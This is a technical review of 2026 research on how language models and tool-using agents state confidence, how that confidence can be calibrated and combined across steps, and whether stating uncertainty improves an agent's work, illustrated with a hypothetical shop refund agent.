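A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might already have done so. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this using the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break directly after an answer cannot depend on a later request for a rating. When they transplanted that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Transplants between two high-confidence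 questions had much less effect.

Kumaran and his co-authors next blocked the model's access to selected parts of the earlier text at the point where it writes its rating. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21%, though only with a short prompt, perhaps because a longer one offers other routes for the information. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result and retrieves it on request. Changing the hidden state that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the hidden state at the line break. The rating therefore seems to come from a separate evaluation of the answer.

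A model's stated confidence may not accurately reflect whether its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a second round, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they gave their ratings. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was as large in the four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, as in the other four. Token probabilities showed no reliable gap.

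This result could arise simply because a model gives its answer whenever its confidence passes some cut-off. Confidence would then predict that choice well even if it were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is correct. Kumaran tested this by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If the remainder were noise, it would predict nothing, and if it were further evidence about the answer, it would predict both the choice and correctness. In the four models without written reasoning, the median AUROC was 0.64 for predicting the choice and 0.49 for predicting correctness, where 0.5 is chance. The test relies on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence for an answer. This is less true of reasoning models, where stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

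A simpler explanation for the finding is that the rating and the later choice are both judgements by one model about the same answer, so they may agree just because they share the same mistakes. Either way, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two models of three billion parameters for the components that inflate stated confidence. They collected questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, then replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They selected the cases in which this replacement lowered the model's confidence and traced which components had been responsible for the higher rating. Most were in the middle and later layers, and much the same ones appeared in all three question sets. Disabling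 3,000 of the more than half a million connections in each model removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings over low ones. The components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct.

Zhao and his co-authors then weakened ten of these components while the models gave their ratings. On a set of questions about people and places, the Llama model's calibration error fell from 57 points to 2. This drop slightly overstates the method's benefit. Going from a moderate to a slightly stronger setting reduced the calibration error from 6 points to 2 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, probably because it made the ratings more uniform.

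Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects its behaviour. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. They then identified the direction in which Gemma 3 27B's hidden states differ between high and low confidence, and pushed the states along it. The model declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Across that range, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%, as expected if it was now attempting questions it had been right to decline.

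This experiment measured confidence from token probabilities, not from a rating the model wrote. It also defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, so raising it makes declining less likely almost by definition. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this objection. It derived the direction used to push confidence up or down from high and low *stated* ratings, collected before the model had the option to decline, and removed the part shared with token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence still made it decline more often. In the earlier study, stated confidence helped predict whether a model would decline, beyond what token probabilities predicted, in all four models tested, although it predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did.

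The four studies largely agree. Stated confidence contains information that token probabilities do not, and that information has more to do with the model's commitment to its answer than with whether the answer is true. The account of a separate evaluation is compatible with the finding about commitment, because an evaluation can draw on more information without being more accurate. Both also fit Xia and colleagues' observation that stated confidence barely changes from one answer to another. The model evaluates the particular answer, but it may give two plausible refunds similar confidence.

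The two studies disagree about whether the model's state just before the answer affects its stated confidence. In the study of how ratings form, interventions at that point did not change stated confidence. In the study of declining to answer, the hidden state at the same point in the same model accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence, and the researchers treat it as a common source for the ratings and the token probabilities. The difference may come from the question format, since the first study mainly used open questions, while multiple-choice questions show the candidate answers in advance and let the model begin weighing them early. Another possible reason is that a hidden state can contain information the model doesn't use, and only an intervention can show use. Neither study settles whether a tool call behaves more like an open answer or a choice from a list.

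### Correcting a biased scale

A shop can correct confidence that is merely too high by using its own records. Suppose staff check 200 past refunds to which the agent gave 90%, and find that 140 were right. They also check 100 at 60%, of which 45 were right. From then on, the software can treat a stated 90% as 70% and a stated 60% as 45%. *Platt scaling* does the same with a smooth curve:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b))

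where a and b are the values that best fit the past cases. As long as a is positive, the correction changes the numbers but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. If stated confidence had nothing to do with success, the best value of a would be close to zero and every action would receive the average success rate.

GPT-5.2-Codex came close to this in the software experiment. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that Platt scaling cut the calibration error of its post-task estimates from 42 points to 1. (If the researchers fitted the scaling to the same hundred tasks, the error on new tasks would be larger.) The AUROC was still 0.58. If the confidence scores of solved and failed tasks follow bell curves of equal width, a reviewer who checked the 20 tasks with the lowest scores out of 100 would find about 15 of the 65 failures, compared with 13 by picking at random.

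The same distinction helps to judge changes to the prompt. Telling the estimating agent to look for bugs lowered confidence for all three models. GPT's estimates dropped by 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. A correction based on past cases could have achieved this without raising the cost from 23 to 52 cents a task. Claude's estimates dropped by 8 points on solved tasks and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed tasks would improve ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

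A team with enough past cases should therefore choose the method that ranks cases best and correct the scale afterwards. In the same experiment, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the task left GPT overconfident by 44 points, more than either estimate alone, but it also gave GPT's best AUROC, 0.68. A developer choosing by calibration would have rejected this method even though it ranked best. The experiment had so few tasks, however, that its lead in ranking may not hold with more.

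Improving a ranking takes information beyond the stated confidence, which the shop sometimes already has. If the agent states 90% confidence for both look-ups, which are right 97% of the time, and address changes, which are right 60% of the time, a single correction would leave them tied, but a separate correction for each type of action would put address changes first in the review queue.

Training can also change how an agent's answers rank by confidence. Xuan and colleagues compared a fixed rescaling of a search agent's confidence with further training that rewarded both right answers and suitable confidence. On Natural Questions, rescaling reduced the smallest model's calibration error from 53 points to 50 and left its AUROC at 0.60. Training reduced the error to 30 points, raised the AUROC to 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy. One version of the reward gave 1 for a right answer and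 subtracted the squared error of the confidence, so right and wrong answers both earned 0 when the confidence was 0. Training with that reward made the model's confidence very accurate but reduced the share of questions it answered correctly from 43% to 22%. The better version gave every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

Correcting stated confidence using past cases assumes that new cases resemble them. The bias varied with the difficulty of the questions in one study, with the tool in another, and with the stage of the task in a third. A correction based on Claude's estimates before a task would lower its later estimates too, making those given three quarters of the way through worse, since they were already too low. The shop would need separate records for each stage at which it asks for confidence, and new ones whenever it changes the model, the tools or the kind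 of request the agent handles.

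## Can confidence in single steps be combined into confidence in the whole task?

The refund agent in the shop example stated 98%, 97%, 90% and 70% for its four steps. A reviewer wants to know how likely the customer is to end up with the right refund and the right address. The simplest estimate multiplies the four numbers, which gives 60%. On long tasks, this rule gives low figures even when confidence in each step is high. Twenty steps at 97% each come to 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and fifty steps come to 22%.

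Multiplying the stated confidence in each step gives the right confidence for the whole task only under strong assumptions. Each stated confidence has to match the step's true chance of success. Errors have to be independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. And any failed step has to make the whole task fail, with no chance of repair.

### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong product

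Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying calibrated confidences for single steps can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps whose success depends on the same toss. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent states 50% for each, so it is perfectly calibrated on each step, and the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds, even though the stated confidence is the same.

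For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimates the success rate of the whole task when errors tend to occur together. Suppose the refund agent finds the right account 90% of the time and refunds the right order 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps succeed 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 85.5%, and if every wrong refund comes from a wrong account it is 90%.

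Multiplying the probabilities for each step gives the exact chance that the whole task succeeds if each one is the chance that the step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of choosing the right account and gets the refund wrong only when the account is wrong. The refund step then has a 100% chance of success given the right account, and the whole task has a 0.9 × 1 = 90% chance. An agent can't reliably supply such numbers, because the history it reads may not show an earlier mistake.

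Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the product too high. If steps given 97% confidence are right 94% of the time, the chance of getting all twenty right is 29%, while multiplying the stated confidences gives 54%. Lin and colleagues measured the effects of both overconfidence and correlated errors. They first had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration error was 16 to 20 percentage points for single answers and 36 to 53 points for whole chains when the single-answer confidences were multiplied. Errors were measurably correlated in only one of the four conditions, where overconfidence contributed 47 points to the calibration error and correlation contributed 5.

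Dependence between steps mattered more on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which each action changes what the agent can do next. A planning program marked a step wrong if it left the agent further from the goal. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, multiplying the true success rates of the first twenty steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong steps, but the agent made none 62% of the time. Over fifty steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

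### Retries and repairs

Agents often notice a failed step and try again. If each step fails 3% of the time and the agent repairs two thirds of the failures, only 1% of steps end in an unrepaired failure, and the chance of completing a twenty-step task rises from 54% to 82%.

Even when an agent recovers from a wrong step, it often fails the task. In the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B took a wrong step in 201 of 512 attempts. In 60% of those it later got back to where it had been, measured by distance from the goal, but it completed the task in only 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent on recovery, since each attempt was limited to fifty. Task difficulty may also contribute, because harder tasks would produce both more wrong steps and more failures. The rule also fails in the other direction, since the published counts imply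 that about a fifth of Qwen's attempts without any wrong step still failed, presumably because the agent wandered until its steps ran out.

An analyst could still multiply the confidence in each step to get confidence in the whole task by counting a step as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. Opening the wrong account would then be a success, because the agent can close it, while paying a stranger would be a failure. Under this definition, the task succeeds exactly when every step does. But judging a step now requires working out whether the rest of the task can still go well, which is the problem the multiplication was meant to solve.

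Tran-Truong and Le (2026) built repairs into the calculation by treating a run as movement between a few states. Suppose that at each step an agent that is on track finishes the task with probability 0.2, goes off track with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on track. An agent that is off track recovers with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays where it is. If r is the chance of eventual success from each state, then

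r(on) = 0.2 + 0.7 × r(on) + 0.1 × r(off)

r(off) = 0.3 × r(on) + 0.5 × r(off)

The solution is 83% for an agent on track and 50% for one off track. A team could estimate the probabilities from past runs. The result depends on how the team defines the states, and someone still has to determine which state the agent is in.

### The last, lowest or average confidence

Simpler rules take the average, lowest or last confidence, which avoids modelling how the steps depend on each other. For the refund agent, the average is 89%, while the lowest and the last are both 70%. The average can hide a serious doubt. For example, nineteen look-ups at 98% and one refund at 40% average 95%. The lowest value keeps that doubt visible, but it can also reflect a single uncertainty that is harmless. The last value comes from the step with the most history to draw on, but that step is often just a closing message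 to the customer.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested such rules on five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. The agents attempted 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Bouchard and Chauhan scored each action by its token probabilities, combined the scores in several ways and checked how well the combined score separated successful runs from failed ones.

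No rule for combining step scores worked for every model and task set. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, the average step score gave an AUROC of 0.73, while the first step's score gave 0.23. For gpt-4o-mini, the lowest step score gave 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks. At 0.24, failed runs usually score higher than successful ones, so a reviewer who followed the ranking would do worse than one who picked runs at random. Of 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. For 21 of them, the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, compared with about six expected by chance.

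Stated confidence might behave differently, since these scores came from token probabilities. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, reports that on mathematics exam questions answered without tools, averaging a model's token scores gave a lower calibration error than using the final score (14% against 19%), but does not report which rule ranks runs better there.

### Scoring the finished run

A developer can ask for one judgement of the whole run instead of combining step scores. Bouchard and Chauhan gave each model the rules, the tool descriptions and the transcript up to its final action, then asked whether the task had succeeded. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks. On the airline tasks, the AUROC was only 0.23 to 0.66 for P(True) and 0.40 to 0.70 for written confidence.

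They also ran each task three more times and compared the runs. One method measures the agreement between two runs by dividing the number of distinct tools used in both by the number used in either. If one run finds the customer, opens the order and issues a refund, and another does the same but also changes the address, the agreement is 3/4. Two runs that use the same tools but refund different items would still agree perfectly, because this method ignores what the agent enters into each tool. A second method avoids this by having another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

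| What is scored | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of the transcript | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement in the final message | Three more runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement in the tools used | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement in outcome, as judged by a model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |

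The averages use the best variant for each model and task set, which favours families with many variants. Token probabilities had a dozen variants and still ranked near the bottom. Judged outcomes had only one, so this selection did not inflate its average of 0.69. However, gpt-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures, and the AUROC fell to 0.34. The samples are also small. The airline set has fifty tasks, and a typical interval extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate.

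Since one extra call did nearly as well as three extra runs, the model's own judgement is the sensible first choice for a shop.

### Passing uncertainty from step to step

Propagation methods try to account for how uncertainty in earlier steps affects later ones. *SAUP* (2024) describes one of the first, which weights each step's uncertainty score by how much the step matters in its situation and combines the results into a total for the run. The weight is higher when the agent's reasoning has drifted from the question or fits poorly with what a tool returned. A version that learns the weights needs people to label situations by hand. Weighting also can't correct a step score that was wrong to begin with, such as 97% confidence in the wrong account.

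*UProp* (2025) divides the uncertainty of a decision into a part that arises at that step and a part inherited from earlier ones:

uncertainty of the decision = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + information shared with them

Suppose the agent opens either of two orders with equal probability and always refunds the one it opened. Opening the order settles which one it will refund, so the refund step itself adds zero uncertainty, but it inherits one bit from the earlier choice. A score taken only at the refund would miss this inherited uncertainty. Computing it exactly would require the probabilities of all the paths the agent might have taken, so the method estimates it by sampling alternative decisions, which adds model calls.

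An early step may affect a much later one, even when the steps between them are unrelated. *RUPA*, the method in *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), therefore represents the run as a graph. Each instruction, action, tool call and observation is a node, and edges connect nodes that depend on one another. RUPA passes uncertainty along these edges and adds it to the uncertainty of the current step. In the shop, uncertainty about the customer's account could carry over directly to the refund, even if the agent had answered a question about opening hours in between.

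*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on the competing answers themselves, each with a weight and some of the model's hidden state, and updates the weights when new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent starts at 70% for the first kettle and 30% for the second, and a photograph from the customer suggests 20% and 80%. If the two sources count equally, the new weights are 45% and 55%, and the agent switches to the second kettle. A trained component sets how much the new evidence counts and can also adjust each answer separately.

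Shi and colleagues tested the method by having a model form an answer from private evidence and pass it, without that evidence, to a second stage that received new facts. They ran SAUP and UProp on the same questions. The AUROC figures for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Method | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | MMLU (mathematics) | HotpotQA (facts from several articles) |
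|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| UProp | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| LProp | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

LProp also did best on all four sets with a second model, Mistral-7B, and used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. But the comparison is uneven, because LProp had training data from each question set. LProp also revises answers, so its AUROC is measured on a different set of answers from the other methods'. It needs hidden states and a ready list of possible answers, both of which are hard to obtain for a refund agent on a closed interface.

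There is less evidence on tool-using agents. Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP's weighting to their runs, and their best version averaged an AUROC of 0.43 on the τ²-bench tasks, compared with 0.53 for the probability of the last action alone. This was only a partial test of SAUP, because its learned version needs labels that the benchmarks they used lack.

### Training on whole runs

A team with records of finished runs can fit a model that predicts success from them, without a theory of how confidence in single steps combines. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, one of the methods Lin and colleagues review, uses features of the entire run, from broad trends to small fluctuations, to produce a calibrated probability of success and indicate what went wrong. Its evaluation covered eight benchmarks and measured both calibration and ranking, including on kinds of task absent from the training data.

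In the experiment with chains of four questions, a model trained on the step confidences removed most of the error from multiplying them, even though it ignored the dependence between steps. This kind of training may need only a few marked runs. On HotpotQA, 25 marked runs improved the calibration of stated confidence in about three quarters of trials, and 200 improved it in almost all trials. The extra runs did not improve the ranking.

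### Comparison with the step number

An estimate made during a run should at least be more accurate than a guess based on how long the agent has been working. To test this, Lin and colleagues had the agent state its confidence in the current action at every step and forecast whether the whole task would succeed. They compared the agent's estimates with forecasts from a simple statistical model that used only the step number.

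Lin and colleagues scored the forecasts using the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE, which they defined. To calculate it, they pair the forecast made at each step, or checkpoint, with the final outcome of the run, then compute the ordinary calibration error over all the pairs. Pooling the steps can hide opposite errors. Suppose agents forecast a 70% chance of success at both step one and step six, with equally many forecasts at each step. If 85% of the runs in the step-one group and 55% in the step-six group succeed, the pooled error is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the success rate at each stage.

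| Agent and task | AUROC: forecast | AUROC: product of step confidences | AUROC: step number | Forecast error, early steps | Forecast error, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 | +30 points | +83 points |

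On HotpotQA, the forecast was slightly better than the step number at ranking but less well calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 12.5 points against 4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step number did better on every measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also run on the HotpotQA questions, and its forecasts ranked better than the step number, which was useless because the runs were so short. Its forecasts were also 25 points too high early in the runs and 61 points too high late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints.

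The step number predicts outcomes well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early, while failing ones tend to continue towards the fiftieth step and so supply most of the late checkpoints. It can help a reviewer spot a run that has gone on too long, but not choose between two agents that are both at step twenty. A pooled AUROC doesn't show whether the agents' forecasts would help with that choice.

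In all four set-ups, confidence in the whole task was too high late in the task. On ALFWorld, however, confidence in single steps was too low throughout and fell further towards the end. A team therefore cannot infer the error in one from the error in the other.

### Deciding midway

Most of the better scores require a finished run, so a reviewer can't use them while the refund agent is working. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a version that could be used during a run by keeping the conversation fixed and resampling only gpt-4o-mini's next action. The best AUROC on airline tasks was 0.59.

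The first mistake may also come with high confidence. On ALFWorld, Qwen made its first wrong step about a third of the way through the run and Llama about a fifth, and their average stated confidence at that step was 86% and 84%, respectively. When the mistake came early, Qwen went on to complete the task only 3% of the time and Llama 6%. A reviewer who waits for stated confidence to drop sharply may therefore step in too late to have much chance of saving the task.

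Any correction to the forecast has to use past runs that reached the same step. On HotpotQA, a single correction for all steps cut the TC-ECE from 12.5 points to 2.8 but barely changed the overconfidence at late steps.

Even with an accurate forecast of failure, a reviewer still has to judge how much stepping in would change the outcome. Two runs may each have a 40% chance of failing, one because the agent may have opened the wrong order and the other because it may have already paid the wrong customer. A question from the reviewer could still prevent failure in the first run, but it would come too late to stop the payment in the second.

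## Does having to state uncertainty improve the agent's work?

Stating confidence could affect an agent's work in several ways. Having to write a confidence score beside the address change may lead the refund agent to choose differently. The score may also stay in the history, where the agent reads its earlier doubt before each later step. Or the program that runs the agent may respond to a low score, such as by making the agent reconsider. People who claim that stated confidence improves performance often treat these effects as one, but the evidence differs greatly between them.

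### Writing a number down

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether merely asking a model to state its confidence changes its answers. They gave open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families eight sets of classification questions, on subjects from grammar to general knowledge. Each model answered the questions twice, and only one of those times was it asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The table gives accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Base models have been trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow requests.

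| Models | With the request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base, first prompt | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Base, second prompt | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | 36.7 | 37.0 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The published test statistics imply a margin of about three points either way, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one. The request lowered the average probability that base models gave their answers, from 0.62 to 0.57 under the first prompt, but did not change how many they got right.

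This result is unsurprising because the models stated their confidence after answering, so only the instruction to do so could have affected the answer. An estimate written before the action could still affect performance, but this experiment does not test that.

The request can also do harm. The prompts contained example confidence scores, and accuracy changed when the researchers tried different examples on three of the tasks. They picked examples that gave good accuracy, so a carelessly written request might give lower accuracy than the table shows.

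A confidence rating written after the answer can still improve results if software uses it. In a small trial, the same researchers had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question sixteen times. Accuracy was 73.1% with a plain majority vote, 75.3% when each vote was weighted by a verbal confidence grade, and 78.3% when each was weighted by a confidence score from 0 to 10. The prompt for the plain vote did not include a confidence request, so some of the gain may come from the difference in wording.

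### Keeping past doubts and acting on new ones

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep their stated confidence in memory, act on it, or do both. After each action, the model states its confidence and explains its concerns, much as in Matsnev's prompt.

With *uncertainty-aware memory*, the program copies the confidence and explanation into the history. Before changing the address, the refund agent would read that it had been only 90% confident in the refund because the order contained two kettles, but it would not have to respond to this.

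With *uncertainty-aware reflection*, the program holds back any action whose confidence is below a cut-off, by default 0.85. It shows the model its own explanation and prompts it for a new response that addresses the concerns. The model produces three of these responses in parallel, each with up to three rounds of revision. The program adds up the confidence for each distinct action and carries out the one with the highest total. Suppose two responses propose asking the customer which kettle broke, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and the third proposes refunding the first kettle, with 0.95. The program asks the customer because that action's total is 1.5, even though the refund has the highest single confidence.

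Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 requests from WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find a product that fits a description. They compared the methods with an agent that states no confidence and with three other ways of using extra computation. The number of tasks solved is in brackets.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
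| No stated confidence | 63.6% (89) | 29.3% (41) |
| Memory only | 65.7% (92) | 31.4% (44) |
| Reflection only | 72.9% (102) | 38.6% (54) |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% (104) | 42.9% (60) |
| Second look at every step | 66.4% (93) | 33.4% (47) |
| Third attempt after two failures | 67.9% (95) | 30.7% (43) |
| Majority vote among six samples per step | 69.5% (97) | 37.1% (52) |

The paper gives only percentages. All but two match a whole number of tasks out of 140. For those two, 33.4% and 69.5%, the table shows the nearest whole number.

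The memory-only agent solved three more tasks than the baseline on each benchmark, which is too few to show that memory helps. Even if it failed no ALFWorld task that the baseline solved, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The six extra tasks together would be fairly good evidence only if it failed no task that the baseline solved on either benchmark, and the paper doesn't report this. The memory-only agent is also asked to state its confidence, while the baseline is not, so any real gain is the combined effect of stating a confidence and keeping it in memory.

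Memory seems to have improved the calibration of the agent's confidence more than its task performance. With the lowest confidence in a run as the estimate for the whole task, calibration error on ALFWorld was 10 points with memory and 26 for the baseline. But this comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline's published prompt has no instruction to state a confidence.

The evidence for reflection is stronger. The agent with reflection solved thirteen more tasks than the baseline on each benchmark, and either difference would be statistically significant if the agent failed no more than about a dozen tasks that the baseline solved. Zhang and colleagues do report such losses on ALFWorld for the agent with both memory and reflection, which solved 20 tasks that the baseline failed and failed 5 that the baseline solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven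 would occur about once in 250 comparisons. The paper describes the 20 tasks as 14.3% of the baseline's failures, but they are 14.3% of all tasks and 39% of the failures.

In one of the five lost tasks, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk. Its confidence was slightly below the cut-off, so the program made it reconsider. The agent then suggested the object might be a pencil, went to look in a drawer and ran out of steps.

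The method also helped with open-ended research. DeepResearch Bench consists of 100 research tasks, each of which requires an agent to write a report. Zhang and colleagues applied reflection to the research plan, before the system ran any searches. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the average score rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100. The same model also graded the reports, so the gain may partly reflect its bias toward certain kinds of plans.

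An agent can also respond to low confidence by asking the user or deferring to a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither.

### The cost of reflection

An agent that reconsiders a step gets extra attempts at it, and these can help even if its stated confidence is uninformative. The majority vote among six samples partly tests this, because it gives the agent more attempts without asking it to state its confidence. With the vote, the agent solved about eight more ALFWorld tasks and eleven more WebShop tasks than the baseline, so extra sampling could account for much of the gain from reflection.

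Memory and reflection together solved seven more tasks than the vote on ALFWorld and eight more on WebShop. With 140 tasks, a lead of that size could easily be due to chance. The vote drew six samples at every step, so it probably used more computation, which counts in favour of reflection. A better test would trigger the same amount of reflection at randomly chosen steps. If that worked as well, it would suggest that the agent's confidence wasn't improving the results.

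Results at different cut-offs also raise doubts about how much the confidence contributes. The results below are from a separate set of ALFWorld runs in which the agent could read its full history.

| Cut-off | Steps that triggered reflection | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35% | 87.1% |
| 0.85 | 36% | 87.9% |
| 0.90 | 77% | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 83% | 90.0% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.90 as the most efficient setting. The agent solved seven more tasks at 0.90 than at 0.80, but it reconsidered more than three quarters of its steps. At that rate, its confidence does little to identify the steps that need attention.

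They estimate that their method uses about 1.4 times as many tokens per ALFWorld task as the baseline, and argue that the higher success rate makes each solved task cheaper. But by their own figures, the success rate rose by a factor of only 1.17 (74.3 ÷ 63.6), so each solved task cost about 20% more. The extra cost could still be worthwhile in a shop, where a mistaken refund costs far more than the tokens.

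The number of model calls is also unclear. For the cut-off of 0.90, the paper lists 2,097 calls and 2,717 steps, although every step needs at least one call. The number of calls listed is almost exactly the number of steps that triggered reflection. With one call per step and three more for each reflection, the total would be about 9,000. But reflection can save steps by ending a fruitless search early. On the ALFWorld tasks that both agents solved, the agent with memory and reflection averaged 13.7 steps, compared with 16.2 for the baseline.

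### Higher confidence in failing plans

Reflection raised the agent's confidence in 92% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the cut-off and history length. The increase was often larger in runs that went on to fail. In successful runs, the agent tended to start with high confidence, which left little room for an increase, whereas in some failing runs it started with doubts, thought of a plausible but wrong justification and became confident in it. Zhang and colleagues call this *delusional confirmation* and give an example in which confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

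This matters for human review too. Suppose the refund agent is 60% confident in refunding the first kettle, then reconsiders and chooses the same refund with 90% confidence. If staff check only actions below 85%, they no longer review the refund, although the agent has learned nothing new about which kettle broke. The program also saves the higher number in the agent's memory, so later steps build on it. A shop that uses reflection could keep both numbers and use the original to decide which cases to review.

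### Inserted doubt

This kind of reflection depends on the agent having low confidence at the steps where it goes wrong. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested separately whether models notice their errors and whether they can repair them. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right. The analysis used only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, to exclude those that were simply too hard for it. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but could not see the stated confidence, found the first error in each of 2,017 attempts. Theron checked 30 attempts by hand and agreed with it on the exact step in 28.

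The models' stated confidence rarely fell much when they made an error. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95% to almost 100%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 9% of errors for Llama and at less than 2% for the other three models. When steps at the same position in a solution were compared, the AUROC for detecting errors from confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

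Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both confidence figures with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The prompt told it to re-examine its earlier steps if its confidence was below 50%. Theron did the same with solutions that were correct so far. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer.

| Model | After a wrong step: 95% → 10% | After correct steps: 95% → 10% | Break-even precision |
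|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% → 38% | 90% → 84% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% → 33% | 76% → 53% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 7% → 9% | 69% → 58% | 81% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 4% → 39% | 90% → 81% | 21% |

A low confidence score helped every model recover from real errors, even though it gave no information about what was wrong. It also led models to abandon sound reasoning, but this effect was not statistically significant for Phi-4, which had few test cases.

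Whether inserting doubt helps overall depends on how often it lands on a real error. The last column gives the share of warnings that must be right for the gains to equal the losses:

break-even precision = loss after correct steps ÷ (gain after wrong steps + loss after correct steps)

For Llama, the loss is 22.8 points and the gain is 15.9, so 59% of the warnings must be right for the gains to offset the losses (22.8 ÷ (22.8 + 15.9)). Warnings based on Llama's own confidence would probably not be that accurate. Its confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If one step in five contained an error, only about 35% of those drops would occur at errors.

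Lowering the stated confidence helped more when the agent was also instructed to re-examine. Changing it from 95% to 10% raised Qwen's success after a wrong step by 15 points with the instruction and 6 points without it. A developer who puts a low confidence into an agent's history should therefore also tell the agent how to respond to it.

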